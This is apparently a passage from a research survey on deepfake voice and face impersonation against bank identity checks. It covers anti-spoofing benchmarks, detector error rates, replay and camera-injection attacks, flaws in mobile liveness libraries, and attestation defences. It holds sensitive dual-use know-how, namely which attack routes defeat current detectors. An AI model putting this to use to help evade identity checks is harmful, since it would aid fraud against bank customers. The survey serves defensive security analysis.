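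*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a detection model on sentences in which editing software had replaced a single word. The researchers work for Neural Defend, the detection company whose model they tested. The model caught between 31% and 37% of the edited files, but it caught all of them when the whole file had also passed through the editor's codec, which compresses and reconstructs sound. The false word was the same in both versions, so the model must have been responding to traces of the codec.

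A detector that relies on such traces can also mistake genuine speech for fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on every kind of fake in a large benchmark, but poor accuracy on genuine speech after compression. A bank using such a detector would reject genuine customers with bad connections.

Noise was an easier problem to address. When Hong and colleagues added background noise at a tenth of the speech's power, their detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training with artificially distorted recordings reduced it to 2.55%, and the rate on clean speech to 0.53%. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists the same distortions as part of the detector's standard training, which conflicts with the comparison. The approach still makes sense, because developers know roughly what noise sounds like and can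 produce as much of it as they need, whereas they can't produce training examples from a generator they don't have.

The paper also reports that the detector's error rate stayed below 1% after MP3 and OGG compression, and suggests that it would therefore work for phone banking. This is weak evidence because the lowest bitrate tested was 100 kilobits per second, while a standard codec for mobile calls uses about 5 to 12 and removes the upper half of the frequencies that the detector normally receives.

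### From ASVspoof 2015 to 2021

Most of what researchers know about progress in detection comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that grew out of a 2013 conference session. The organisers release genuine and fake speech for training, and teams then score a second set of recordings that contains different attacks.

The first challenge, in 2015, asked teams to detect synthesised and converted speech. The 2017 edition focused on replay attacks, in which an attacker plays a recording through a loudspeaker. In 2019 the organisers introduced attacks made with neural networks, including WaveNet and Tacotron, which had made synthetic speech much more natural.

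Detectors can now identify almost all of the 2019 attacks. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured an equal error rate of 0.15% on them for XLS-R with AASIST, the combination Hong and colleagues used, and 1.89% for AASIST alone.

The 2021 edition changed both the attacks and the transmission. According to *Spooftral* (2026), one task passed the speech through telephone codecs and another through media compression such as MP3, and teams had to train on the 2019 data. This restriction made the challenge a fair test of whether a detector built for one set of attacks works on later ones. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the organisers' summary of 54 teams' results, concludes that detectors were somewhat robust to compression but generalised poorly to speech from other source collections. In a separate task on replayed speech, detectors showed promise in real rooms but were not robust to differences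 between real and simulated rooms.

Hong and colleagues later ran their Mandarin-trained detector on the English recordings from 2021, with equal error rates of 3.48% on the telephone task and 4.59% on the compression task. They present this as a test of whether detection carries over to another language, but the generators were also unfamiliar to the detector, and the error rates were still far below 24.84%. An unfamiliar generator therefore doesn't always defeat a detector, and the older generators in this collection seem to have left traces the detector could use.

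### ASVspoof 5

The fifth ASVspoof challenge, in 2024, was much harder than earlier ones, which drew on about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a new collection in which almost 2,000 volunteers recorded themselves on their own equipment. Its evaluation set for detectors contains 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings, and none of the set's 16 attacks appear in the training data.

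The attackers also had more help, since they could test their clones on stand-in matchers and detectors and tune their systems before producing the final recordings. Seven of the 16 attacks added an adversarial filter, which alters the sound slightly to mislead a model. One kind targets detectors and another targets matchers.

The organisers' own matcher, also an ECAPA-TDNN network, had an equal error rate of 5% with ordinary strangers as impostors and a much higher rate with the cloned voices. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' result on a larger scale and in another language.

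Detectors that had done well in earlier years performed much worse on the new data. AASIST, retrained on that data, had an equal error rate of 29.12%, compared with less than 2% on the 2019 attacks. The best team using only the official training data reached 8.61%, while the best team allowed to add outside data and large pre-trained speech models reached 2.59%. Pre-training on large amounts of genuine speech seems to be the most effective improvement so far, probably because it gives the detector a better model of normal human speech.

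Newer speech generators are not necessarily harder to detect. In a fuller analysis of the results, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that for teams limited to official data, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the easiest were two modern zero-shot systems. For teams using pre-trained models, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a cloning system from 2022. XTTS, released two years later by the same open-source project, was among the easy ones.

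The challenge also exposed a practical problem that the equal error rate hides. To calculate that rate, testers choose the threshold after they have seen the right answers, but a bank has to choose one beforehand. ASVspoof 5 therefore ranked detectors by a cost:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The factor of 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as serious as rejecting a genuine recording (0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 10) = 1.9). With both error rates at 2.59%, the winning team's detection cost is (1.9 + 1) × 0.0259, or 0.075, the lowest in the challenge.

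At a threshold fixed in advance, however, the same detector accepted every fake, which gave it a cost of 1. The threshold was −0.64, on a scale where negative values indicate suspicious speech and positive values indicate genuine speech. The team's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so every recording passed. A bank that installed this detector, the most accurate one, with that threshold would have had no protection. A simple conversion of the scores largely fixes the problem. The third-placed team had calibrated its scores, and its cost at the preset threshold was only 0.14.

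### Deciding identity and authenticity together

A voice check needs to reject both strangers and clones. The second track of ASVspoof 5 tested this on telephone-quality speech. Its cost measure combines three errors:

cost = 1.58 × (share of genuine customers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted)

A system that accepts every caller has an error score of 1, and lower scores are better. The organisers' matcher scored 0.69 without a detector. The best entry limited to official data scored 0.28. The winner of the open category, which allowed outside data, scored 0.08 using one matcher and a dozen detectors. Wang and colleagues note that teams put most of their effort into detecting fakes, which suggests that they expected to gain more from detection than from better matching.

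Separate matchers and detectors have to be combined somehow, and the right combination can change when the attacks do. Several research groups have instead trained a single model to make both decisions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, give their model a reference recording and a new one and train it to choose between three explanations: the new recording comes from the customer, from another person, or from a machine. The decision depends on a ratio:

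ratio = P(recording | customer) ÷ [0.16 × P(recording | stranger) + 0.84 × P(recording | fake)]

Each P is the probability of the recording under that explanation, and the weights reflect how common the service expects strangers and fakes to be among impostors. Suppose a recording fits "customer" and "fake" equally well and could not have come from a stranger. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.2, which is almost no evidence for the customer, however closely the voice matches the voiceprint. The service can also change the weights without retraining the model, and can see whether a recording was rejected for the wrong voice or for signs of synthesis.

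Tan and colleagues compared their model with two earlier joint systems. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech and fakes from 23 text-to-speech systems, their model had a detection cost of 0.13, compared with 0.24 for the better of the two earlier systems. On ASVspoof 5, all three had a cost of about 0.60. A larger pre-trained network lowered the cost to 0.45, and the remaining errors came mostly from the adversarial attacks and from MaryTTS.

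The researchers also adjusted the weights to assume that only 0.5% of calls were fake, which is still probably far more than most banks receive. The cost was 0.86, not much better than accepting everyone. When nearly all callers are honest, wrongly rejecting even a small share of them offsets most of the benefit of catching the few fakes.

Other joint systems show the same gap between collections. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system trained on SpoofCeleb that had a cost of 0.04 on that collection and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (October 2026) reports equal error rates for its detector of 0.03% on SpoofCeleb and 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. The ASVspoof 5 rate ranged from 0.48% for XTTS to 7.74% for YourTTS, but varied much less between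 telephone codecs. Combining the speaker and spoofing decisions gives a service a more sensible rule for accepting callers, but doesn't help the detector recognise unfamiliar fakes.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

In most of these experiments, the attacker makes a clone without first studying the defence, as a more capable attacker would. In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published an attack designed to overcome the countermeasures against synthetic speech that developers had added to voice authentication. It succeeded up to 99% of the time within six tries, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* (2023).

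The 99% figure was the best result, not the average. If each try had the same independent chance of success, 99% would correspond to about 54% per try, so a service that locked the account after three failures would still let the attacker in 90% of the time. Limiting attempts is therefore not good protection against this attack, though it is when the attacker's chance on each try is small.

The adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5 are the closest to a large-scale follow-up. For teams limited to official data, the filter designed to fool detectors made one cloning system considerably harder to detect. The gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks was much smaller for teams using pre-trained models. By November 2026, Neural Defend's model detected at least 99.9% of recordings from every adversarial attack in the collection.

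This is real progress against the attacks of 2024, but it does not repeat the Waterloo experiment. The ASVspoof contributors tuned their attacks against stand-in detectors, but no one could adjust the recordings after seeing how a contestant's detector responded. Selvarajan and colleagues state that they did not assess attacks that adapt to their model. A frontier-level impersonator would adapt, either by querying the service or by practising on a similar detector. The most important gap in the laboratory evidence is how well the best current detectors would resist such attacks.

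### The latest results

Detection of attacks that don't adapt has improved quickly since 2024. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) set up a public leaderboard with 14 test collections and found that many systems had high error rates on speech unlike their training data. By November 2026, four commercial detectors on that leaderboard had equal error rates of 0.38% to 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 recordings, and Neural Defend reported 0.14% on the full evaluation set.

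| Detector | Year | Equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST, the organisers' baseline | 2024 | 29.12% |
| Best entry with official data only | 2024 | 8.61% |
| Best entry with outside data | 2024 | 2.59% |
| Four commercial detectors on Speech DF Arena | 2026 | 0.38% to 0.79% |
| ARCAS 290M | 2026 | 0.14% |

The last model missed 302 of 542,086 fakes and wrongly flagged 219 of 138,688 genuine recordings. Its equal error rate rose only from 0.05% on uncompressed speech to between 0.10% and 0.29% on the three codecs that imitate low-bandwidth calls. Earlier detectors had performed much worse under those conditions, so telephone compression alone no longer seems to be a serious obstacle to detection.

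ASVspoof 5 has been public since 2024, however, and its generators are no longer new. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector trained partly on the official training sets of some of the benchmarks used to evaluate it. Its developers correctly argue that the attacks in the training and test sets differ, but familiarity with the speakers, equipment and compression can also help. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* found that training on ASVspoof 5's own source data halved the error rate. Neural Defend did not fine-tune for particular benchmarks, but its paper does not list the generators in its training data, so outsiders cannot tell which test generators were unseen.

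Li and colleagues ran a tougher test, using 24,529 short clips in 14 languages, genuine and fake, of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms. Eleven research detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50%, where guessing would give 50%. The combination that reached 0.15% on the 2019 attacks had a rate of 49.40%. One detector's rate on the French clips was 80%, much worse than guessing, which suggests that it relied on a cue that was misleading in those recordings.

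They then trained one design on eight different collections in turn. Its error rate on the social media clips ranged from 49.40% down to 27.65%, depending on the collection. The lowest rate came from training on SpoofCeleb, whose genuine speech comes from ordinary online video. Neural Defend's model had an error rate of 11.05% on the same clips and missed about a fifth of the fakes. Some of these errors may be due to wrong labels, since the researchers classified some clips as fake because the speaker said something wildly out of character. Social media clips also differ from phone calls because they contain music and have been compressed repeatedly.

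The most worrying result for a bank is that a detection model missed far more fakes after they had been played through a loudspeaker. Selvarajan and colleagues tested their model on EchoFake, a collection with fakes from 11 cloning systems released between 2023 and 2025. It caught 99.84% of the original files, but only 57.62% when someone had played the same kind of fakes through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on a phone, laptop or earbuds. The loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone had blurred the traces of synthesis.

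Vahl's test at home was similar, with a clone played from an iPad into a phone. The EchoFake recordings did not go through a bank's telephone system, so the rates may differ there. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a detector misses 42% of replayed clones and a matcher accepts 43% to 83% of clones, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment. If their errors are independent and replay doesn't lower the similarity score, 18% to 35% of attempts would get past both.

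Training a detector on replayed speech helps, but again the benefit depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. A detector trained on EchoFake's recordings had an equal error rate of 0.27% when the speakers, generators and playback conditions were similar to those in training. When they were new, the best detector trained on EchoFake had a rate of 11.86%, worse than the 7.74% of Neural Defend's model. A bank could also treat any sign of a loudspeaker as suspicious, whether or not the speech sounds synthetic. That would not stop an attacker who feeds the clone straight into the line, but detectors work best on such audio because playback has not blurred it.

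### Are detectors catching up?

An optimistic reading of this record is that today's public cloning systems still leave traces that a machine can find, whatever the statistical limit on detection may be. On a fixed collection of difficult fakes, the best equal error rate fell from 2.59% to 0.14% in a little over two years. On the independent Podonos leaderboard, which uses recent cloned voices and hides the labels from developers, Neural Defend's model ranked first of 28 systems with 99.93% accuracy. Human listeners recognise current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time, according to a 2026 study that Selvarajan and colleagues cite.

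On a pessimistic reading, detectors only ever catch the previous generation of fakes. The ASVspoof 5 scores can't refute this, because a detector from 2026 would be expected to catch clones from 2024 even if it were true. Error rises sharply when researchers change the generator or the recording conditions, which supports the pessimistic reading.

Whether a detector catches a generator depends mostly on whether its training data contained something similar, so the pessimistic reading puts too much weight on age. Hong and colleagues' eight unseen generators come from papers dated 2022 to 2024, so their detector was failing on systems that were already public. The old MaryTTS defeated detectors that caught modern cloning systems, and YourTTS remains harder to catch than its successor. Developers can add speech from any generator they can get hold of to their training data, and the best companies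 now seem to do this for most public ones.

The answer therefore depends on the attacker. A bank with a current detector and a properly set threshold probably has a good chance of catching a fraudster who uses a popular cloning service and sends the output directly into a call. The same fraudster may do better by playing the output through a cheap loudspeaker. A frontier-level impersonator can build a private generator, test its output against available detectors, and use only the output that passes. The developer of the bank's detector needs examples of that output for training, but may never receive one if the bank doesn't notice the fraud.

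## Security tests of face liveness products and of defences against video injection

A remote face check can fail because the software accepts a fake face as real, or because an injection attack replaces the camera's footage before the software analyses it. Two older studies of commercial products found both problems common.

### Deepfakes against commercial liveness services

For *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues built LiveBugger, a program that generates deepfakes and submits them automatically to liveness services. They tested the services of six large Chinese vendors, identified only by code, and paid for access as ordinary customers. LiveBugger had one photograph of each victim and six methods of swapping or animating a face. A fake counted as a success only if it passed the liveness check, the face match and any deepfake detector, so the paper's "overall evasion rate"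 is an attack acceptance rate for all these checks combined.

| What the user must supply | Services tested | Attack acceptance rate with the most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| A single image | 5 | 56% to over 95% |
| A short video without instructions | 5 | Over 40% at every service, over 90% at one |
| A video of the user speaking given digits | 4 | Over 60% at one service |
| A video of given movements, such as a head turn | 2 | Up to 80% |

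The digits and movements added little security. One vendor advertised lip-reading, but its service accepted a video in which the lips didn't move at all. The service apparently checked the sound and the face separately. Only one vendor properly matched lip movements to the digits. Its check stopped every fake with the wrong lip movements, but fakes with the right ones still got through.

Only two of the six vendors had a deepfake detector, and the results for one of them were mixed. That vendor's liveness check passed nearly all the videos from one animation method, and its detector then blocked every one. But the detector passed about 60% of face-swapped videos and only 37% of genuine ones, so it was responding to something other than authenticity. The vendor's customers probably fared better, because the genuine videos in the test came from a research collection with varied lighting.

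An attacker who tailors a method to the checks can do much better than these averages. When Li and colleagues did this with one animation method, its acceptance rate rose from 22% to 92% at one vendor and from 5% to 20% at another. Women may also be easier to impersonate than men at one service, whose liveness check passed 78% of genuine videos of women and 46% of genuine videos of men.

Services from Germany, France and South Korea did no better, accepting between 52% and 90% of the fakes. The German service accepted 84% of deepfakes in its basic check and 82% when it also required movements, although its vendor had already passed laboratory tests at two levels of the international standard on presentation attacks. The results are consistent because the laboratory held fakes up to a camera, while LiveBugger uploaded files. Li and colleagues also found that presentation attacks hardly ever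 worked against the Chinese services.

Uploading files tests whether a service recognises a fake, but not how hard it is to get the fake into an app. To test that, the researchers replaced the camera's video with fakes on devices they controlled. Demonstration apps from three of four vendors accepted most of the fakes, as did all four customer apps tested. The customer apps were for an airline, an insurer, a financial technology company and a city's citizen card, and each had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. The tests were small, with five volunteers or five target faces, but they show that none of the customer apps reliably detected that the video had not come from the camera.

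The vendors acknowledged the findings, and one announced that it was joining a deepfake detection project. Joining the project is a reasonable response to the uploaded fakes, but it doesn't address the replaced camera.

### Flaws that require no deepfake

A year later, Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, examined what an attacker could do with a photograph of the victim and a phone under the attacker's full control, but no deepfake. They analysed 18 Android libraries, the ready-made components that developers use to add a face check to an app, and found insecure design or programming in 11 of them. For *Living a Lie* (2024), the same team scanned 18,096 apps and identified face libraries in 802 of them, which together had more than 100 million downloads. The flaws affected about 40% of these 802 apps. Most of the apps using these libraries were financial apps.

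The flaws arise from how developers divide the work between the phone and the server. Sending a whole video to the server is safer, but it means uploading around a hundred frames instead of one to three, which is slow on a poor connection. Most apps therefore run at least part of the liveness check on the phone and send the server a result and a picture, but the phone's owner can alter anything the phone does.

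Some libraries let the phone determine which movements the user had to make or how strictly to judge them. Others didn't bind the liveness result to the picture, so an attacker could pass the check in person and then send the victim's photograph with the result. The server would match that photograph to the victim's reference image, and the attacker would get in even though neither the liveness model nor the face matcher had made an error.

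Some vendors had added protections that did not address these attacks. One kind collected sensor readings to detect emulators (programs that imitate a phone), but the attackers used real phones. Another ran a second check on the server for photographs of printouts or screens, but the attacker had the victim's original image file and did not need to photograph a copy.

Wang and colleagues report no replies from the vendors. They blame the face-recognition companies for leaving insecure options open and the firms that build the libraries into banking apps for using them badly. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), by a separate team, likewise argues that earlier research concentrated on the machine learning and neglected the procedure around it.

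Ordinary security engineering can fix most of these flaws. The server can choose the movements, check the video itself, and require a cryptographic code that ties all parts of the message together. But the server will still be checking whatever video the phone sends, including one that the attacker injected before the upload.

### Why a sound liveness model accepts injected video

Developers train a liveness model to distinguish camera footage of a live person from camera footage of a print, a screen or a mask. If an attacker injects an old video-call recording of the victim, "live" is the correct classification, because the recording is camera footage of a live person, with no screen glare or mask edges. The service's error is to take this result to mean that the person was just in front of this phone.

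Let x be the footage and A(x) the probability that the model accepts it. The model receives only x, so

P(accept | x, from the camera) = P(accept | x, injected) = A(x)

If the two streams contain the same pixels, extra training cannot help a detector tell them apart. A defender needs either a trace that the injection leaves in the pixels or evidence from outside them. Random gestures help against old recordings, but not necessarily against a live face swap.

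Carta divides defences against injection into two classes. One looks for signs of replay or synthesis in the media itself. The other targets the method of delivery, for example by analysing session data or protecting the app and camera against tampering.

### Newer tests of commercial products

The US Department of Homeland Security ran the largest recent tests, which cover only presentation attacks. In a round before 2025, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Another system had an error rate of 88% on printouts and screens, compared with a median of 2%. Results also varied considerably with the model of phone.

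The next round tested six active and twelve passive systems, and its results came out in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three active systems but only one passive system met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks. That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3%, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system accepted no attacks and rejected about 6% of genuine users.

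In 2026 a buyer could still choose a liveness product that failed against fakes held up to a camera, though several good ones were available. Face unlock on phones is weaker still. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that the British consumer group Which? unlocked 133 of 208 phones with a printed photograph in tests since October 2022. This result matters for any app that relies on the phone's own face unlock rather than the remote checks that banks buy.

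Some vendors have also commissioned injection tests. The laboratory Ingenium spent 40 days on iProov's product without finding a working injection method, and the product wrongly rejected 1.3% of genuine users, as SecurityBrief Asia reports. FaceTec hired the security firm Praetorian, which tried to decrypt, edit and otherwise tamper with the data FaceTec's software sends. None of these attacks worked, according to the company announcement described in Biometric Update's *FaceTec liveness stops all Level 4 biometric spoof, bypass attacks*. BixeLab tested Oz Forensics' product with deepfakes, recordings and blended faces, and examined its checks for virtual cameras, emulators and altered phones, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*.

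These results are an improvement on 2022, when every customer app that Li and colleagues tried accepted an injected deepfake. But vendors have little reason to announce failed tests, so we can infer little about the average product from the published results. None of these tests used LiveBugger's design, in which outsiders chose the vendors and published all the results. Attackers still use this route. Promon, which sells protection for mobile apps, found in its *App Threat Report Q4 2025* (2025) that attacks on the app itself were the most common kind against banks' face checks. The best products have probably fixed the weaknesses that LiveBugger and *Living a Lie* exposed, but it is unclear how many others have.

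### Comparing the video with a registered image

A service that verifies a customer usually already holds a picture of the right person, such as the portrait on an identity document. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, use that picture to help detect deepfakes. A face-recognition network f turns each video frame x and the registered image r into embeddings. The detector then computes two series of differences:

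change between frames = f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ)

difference from the registered image = f(xₜ) − f(r)

A second network assesses the whole sequence. A genuine face gives a fairly steady embedding, while software that redraws the face in every frame can make the embedding change from one frame to the next, even if no single frame looks wrong.

The researchers trained their detector on 403 genuine and 850 fake videos from a Korean collection. Its AUC was 0.957 on videos of other people from that collection, but 0.76, 0.85 and 0.80 on three other collections. Like the voice detectors in the previous section, face detectors evidently perform worse on unfamiliar material.

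The registered image also contributed less than the paper's title suggests. With the same face-recognition network, the changes between frames alone gave an AUC of 0.942, and adding the registered image raised it only to 0.954. The quality of the network mattered far more. With the weakest of three networks, the AUC on the other collections fell to between 0.51 and 0.58, little better than chance.

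The method's clearest advantage is with poor footage, which matters because an attacker can choose to send a blurry video. The strongest blur lowered its AUC on one dataset from 0.76 to about 0.72. Two other detectors did better on sharp video, at 0.82 and 0.84, but fell to about 0.48 and 0.55 under that blur.

The detector relies on the registered image being genuine, so an impostor whose own face is already on file would pass the comparison. The detector also checks for signs of manipulation, and would find few in an injected genuine recording of the victim. Developers of face-swapping models already train them on the same kind of embedding, so they could presumably train them to flicker less.

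### Traces of the route in the picture

Another approach examines the video for signs of how it reached the service. Husseini and Dugelay, in *Towards Secure Authentication*, base theirs on the fact that most internet video has been compressed. If an app took uncompressed frames straight from the camera, compression traces would suggest injection, even in a genuine recording of the victim.

A classifier trained on patches from ordinary video, not specifically faces, was tested on a separate collection. Its AUC was between 0.979 and 0.993 for four common compression methods and 0.965 for one that was absent from the training data. At the highest quality setting of one method, the AUC was 0.498, which is chance. The classifier would find little evidence of a face swap that an attacker generates in real time and never compresses heavily. The defence also requires access to frames that many apps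 and browsers don't provide.

Tiny differences between the pixels of a camera's sensor add a faint, stable noise pattern to every picture, so a service could record the pattern of a customer's camera at enrolment and look for it later. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), face-swapped videos passed a simple liveness test based on blinking and eye movements but failed this noise test. The noise test result is more interesting, because the liveness test was the researchers' own program and much weaker than a commercial product. But photographs that the victim has posted online may carry the same pattern, and a capable attacker could try to extract it and add it to a fake.

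### Testing how the camera behaves

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity verification company Verigram built a detector that looks for virtual cameras, which are programs that imitate a physical camera, without using the picture. They tested how the camera responds to requests because its name did not identify the software in 74% of their attack sessions.

During the session, the web page sends the camera several requests to change its picture size and frame rate. It records each request, what the browser reported, what the camera delivered and how long the change took. A physical camera often needs time to reconfigure, while a program can make or fake the change almost at once. In one pair of sessions with the same operating system and browser, four of the physical camera's six size changes took more than 50 times as long as the virtual camera's. The virtual camera also stopped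 changing size partway through, while the physical one continued.

No single response identifies a virtual camera on every device, so the researchers trained models on all the measurements together. The combined model had a high AUC, but its results at fixed thresholds were much weaker.

| Virtual-camera attacks accepted | Genuine sessions rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

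The paper describes the false alarm rate as low, but even the most lenient of these settings rejects one genuine user in seven. If one session in a thousand were an attack, then out of 100,000 sessions that setting would stop 90 of the 100 attacks and reject about 14,600 genuine users, or 162 for every attack stopped.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues see the detector as one layer among several, which is a more promising use. The detector examines the camera while a liveness check examines the face, so each has a reasonable chance of catching attacks that the other misses. But the service would still need another way to verify the 14.6% of genuine users who fail, such as a staff member or a branch visit, and attackers could try to use that route too.

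The mix of devices may have inflated the model's results. Attacks made up 225 of the 234 Linux sessions but only about 4% of Android sessions. The model wasn't given the name of the operating system, but cameras respond differently on different systems, so part of its success could come from recognising Linux. However, the researchers say that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, so these figures may understate what a big vendor can achieve.

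The method works only against virtual cameras. It would miss an attacker who replaces genuine images after the camera has delivered them, because the camera's responses would be unchanged. An attacker could also falsify the responses. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues argue that this would take more expertise and effort than it is worth, which is probably true for most fraudsters. But a frontier-level impersonator is assumed to have the expertise, and would need to write the software only once.

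This defence nevertheless has an advantage over any check that judges the face. Better generators make fake faces harder to recognise, but they do not make it harder to detect the virtual camera that delivers them. To get past this defence, an attacker needs control over the device rather than a more convincing fake.

### Motion of the phone during the selfie

People move a phone in a fairly regular way when they take a selfie, and the phone's sensors record the movement. For *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) collected 375 genuine motion sequences from 30 people using a commercial identity app. People typically raised the phone towards the vertical, held it still for about a second after the picture, and then tilted it back. A video injected into an emulator, or shown to a phone on a stand,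 wouldn't come with this movement.

The researchers trained detectors on genuine sequences only, so that any unusual movement would count as suspicious. They tested them on three kinds of stand-in for injection attacks, not on real ones. The detector with the lowest false acceptance rate accepted 32.0% of the attacks, a simple average over the three kinds, and wrongly rejected 2.37% of genuine sequences. Another rejected no genuine sequences but accepted 43.8% of the attacks.

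| Stand-in for an attack | Sequences | Accepted by the detector with the 32.0% average |
|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or stand, facing a photograph on a screen | 6 | 0% |
| Phone in the hand, facing another screen | 11 | 18.2% |
| Genuine movement with the moment of capture shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds | 18 | 77.8% |

The average depends heavily on how the stand-ins are weighted. If every sequence counts equally, the detector accepted 16 of 35, or 46%. The groups are also so small that even when the detector accepted none of six sequences, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 46%, at 95% confidence. The detector had the most trouble catching the shifted sequences, which were meant to represent the delays of live face-swapping or injection.

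An attacker can also hold a real phone normally while software on it replaces only the video. The motion is then genuine, and Rantahalvari and colleagues state that motion evidence alone can't stop such an attack. They also cite earlier work in which researchers fed false sensor readings to Android apps without taking over the operating system, though some of those methods have since been blocked. In effect, the method catches attackers who overlook motion or don't make the effort to fake it.

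The researchers also tested whether the movement could identify the user. Their best configuration had an equal error rate of 1.07%, but everyone used the same phone, sitting down, in a single session, and the classifier had been trained on all 30 people. A more realistic version, trained only on ten sequences from the user it had to recognise, accepted between 59% and 80% of other people, depending on the method.

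A service can also actively cause a movement and look for its effect in the video. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) proposes making the phone vibrate while the user holds still for a few seconds. Because the service triggers the vibration on that particular phone, its effect is harder to imitate than ordinary hand movement, at least until attackers simulate the vibration.

### Attestation of the app and the camera

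The methods described so far infer a video's source from indirect signs. With attestation, the device supplies signed evidence instead. For an app, the server sends a random number that it uses only once. Protected hardware in the phone, or the phone maker's service, then signs a statement containing that number, the identity of the app and the condition of the operating system. The server checks the signature and the number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. Apple and Google both offer developers such a service.

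Reliable app attestation would have made the attacks in *The Living Dead* much harder, because those attacks required full control of the phone and changes to how the app behaved. Attestation helps less when a service runs in a web browser, because a web page generally can't get signed evidence about the camera. A service that requires attestation also has to turn away customers with old or unusual phones, or offer them a weaker check that attackers can use too.

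*Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that an app's signature on a video proves only that this app on this device received these pixels, so app attestation doesn't establish where they came from. In nearly all phones and cameras, the link between the image sensor and the processor is neither encrypted nor authenticated, and hardware already on sale can feed a different video into it. A genuine app on an unaltered phone could then validly sign a deepfake.

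Jang proposes to protect the whole path, starting at the sensor. The sensor and the processor first authenticate each other with cryptographic keys, so the processor rejects a substitute camera. The sensor then encrypts each frame and attaches an authentication code, a short value computed from the frame and a secret key. If anyone changes the frame in transit, the code no longer matches. A counter in each frame makes replayed old footage detectable. An isolated part of the processor, which apps and the operating system can't access, checks the frames, converts them to a normal file and signs it with a key that never leaves that area. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

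The car industry already has a counterpart to the first half of this, a standard for camera links that protects the data driving systems rely on. Jang's design is described in a white paper that reports no results from attacks, so the claim that it can "guarantee" the origin of a picture is premature. The security company ElcomSoft defeated Canon's and Nikon's systems for authenticating photographs by extracting signing keys from their cameras. Keeping the key in isolated hardware makes extraction harder, but an attacker who succeeded could sign any number of fakes until the manufacturer noticed and withdrew the key.

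Husseini and Dugelay also consider hardware signing the ideal solution. They note that it would require hardware makers, operating system developers, software providers and liveness vendors to work together, which has not happened yet. Until it does, services have to rely on app attestation and indirect signs such as the camera's behaviour.

Camera attestation cannot stop an attacker from pointing an unaltered phone at a screen showing a live face swap, and the phone would sign the result. However, this turns the injection attack back into a presentation attack, and the picture contains traces of the screen. The best products in the 2026 government test stopped nearly all fakes of that general kind. Camera attestation and liveness detection therefore work much better together than either does alone, because attestation forces the attacker to show the fake to a real camera, and liveness models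 are built to detect fakes shown that way.

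## Experiments with live challenges to the person on the line

A service can ask the person on the line to do something unpredictable, such as whisper a sentence, cover one eye or press a finger into a cheek. *DF-Captcha* (2022), an early proposal for such challenges, calls for tasks that are easy for a person and extremely hard for a deepfake model. Any unpredictable request stops a recording, but a live face swap copies its operator's movements. A useful challenge therefore has to disrupt the synthesis so that the fake looks or sounds wrong, or arrives late.

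Live challenges can work because synthesisers learn from a narrow range of behaviour. A face-swapping model is trained mostly on images of people facing the camera with nothing in the way, and a voice converter is trained mostly on normal speech. An attacker can try to train on a wider range, but few people have left recordings of themselves singing or talking with a hand over the mouth.

In *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test for telephone calls. The caller must perform a requested task, and the response must begin within about a second, sound natural and match the voice from earlier in the call. Comparing the voices stops an attacker from switching off the voice converter during the task, and checking that the task was performed stops the attacker from skipping it. Asking the caller to read out a random sentence, as an older system did,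 no longer stops a live voice converter.

### Requested movements against two current tools

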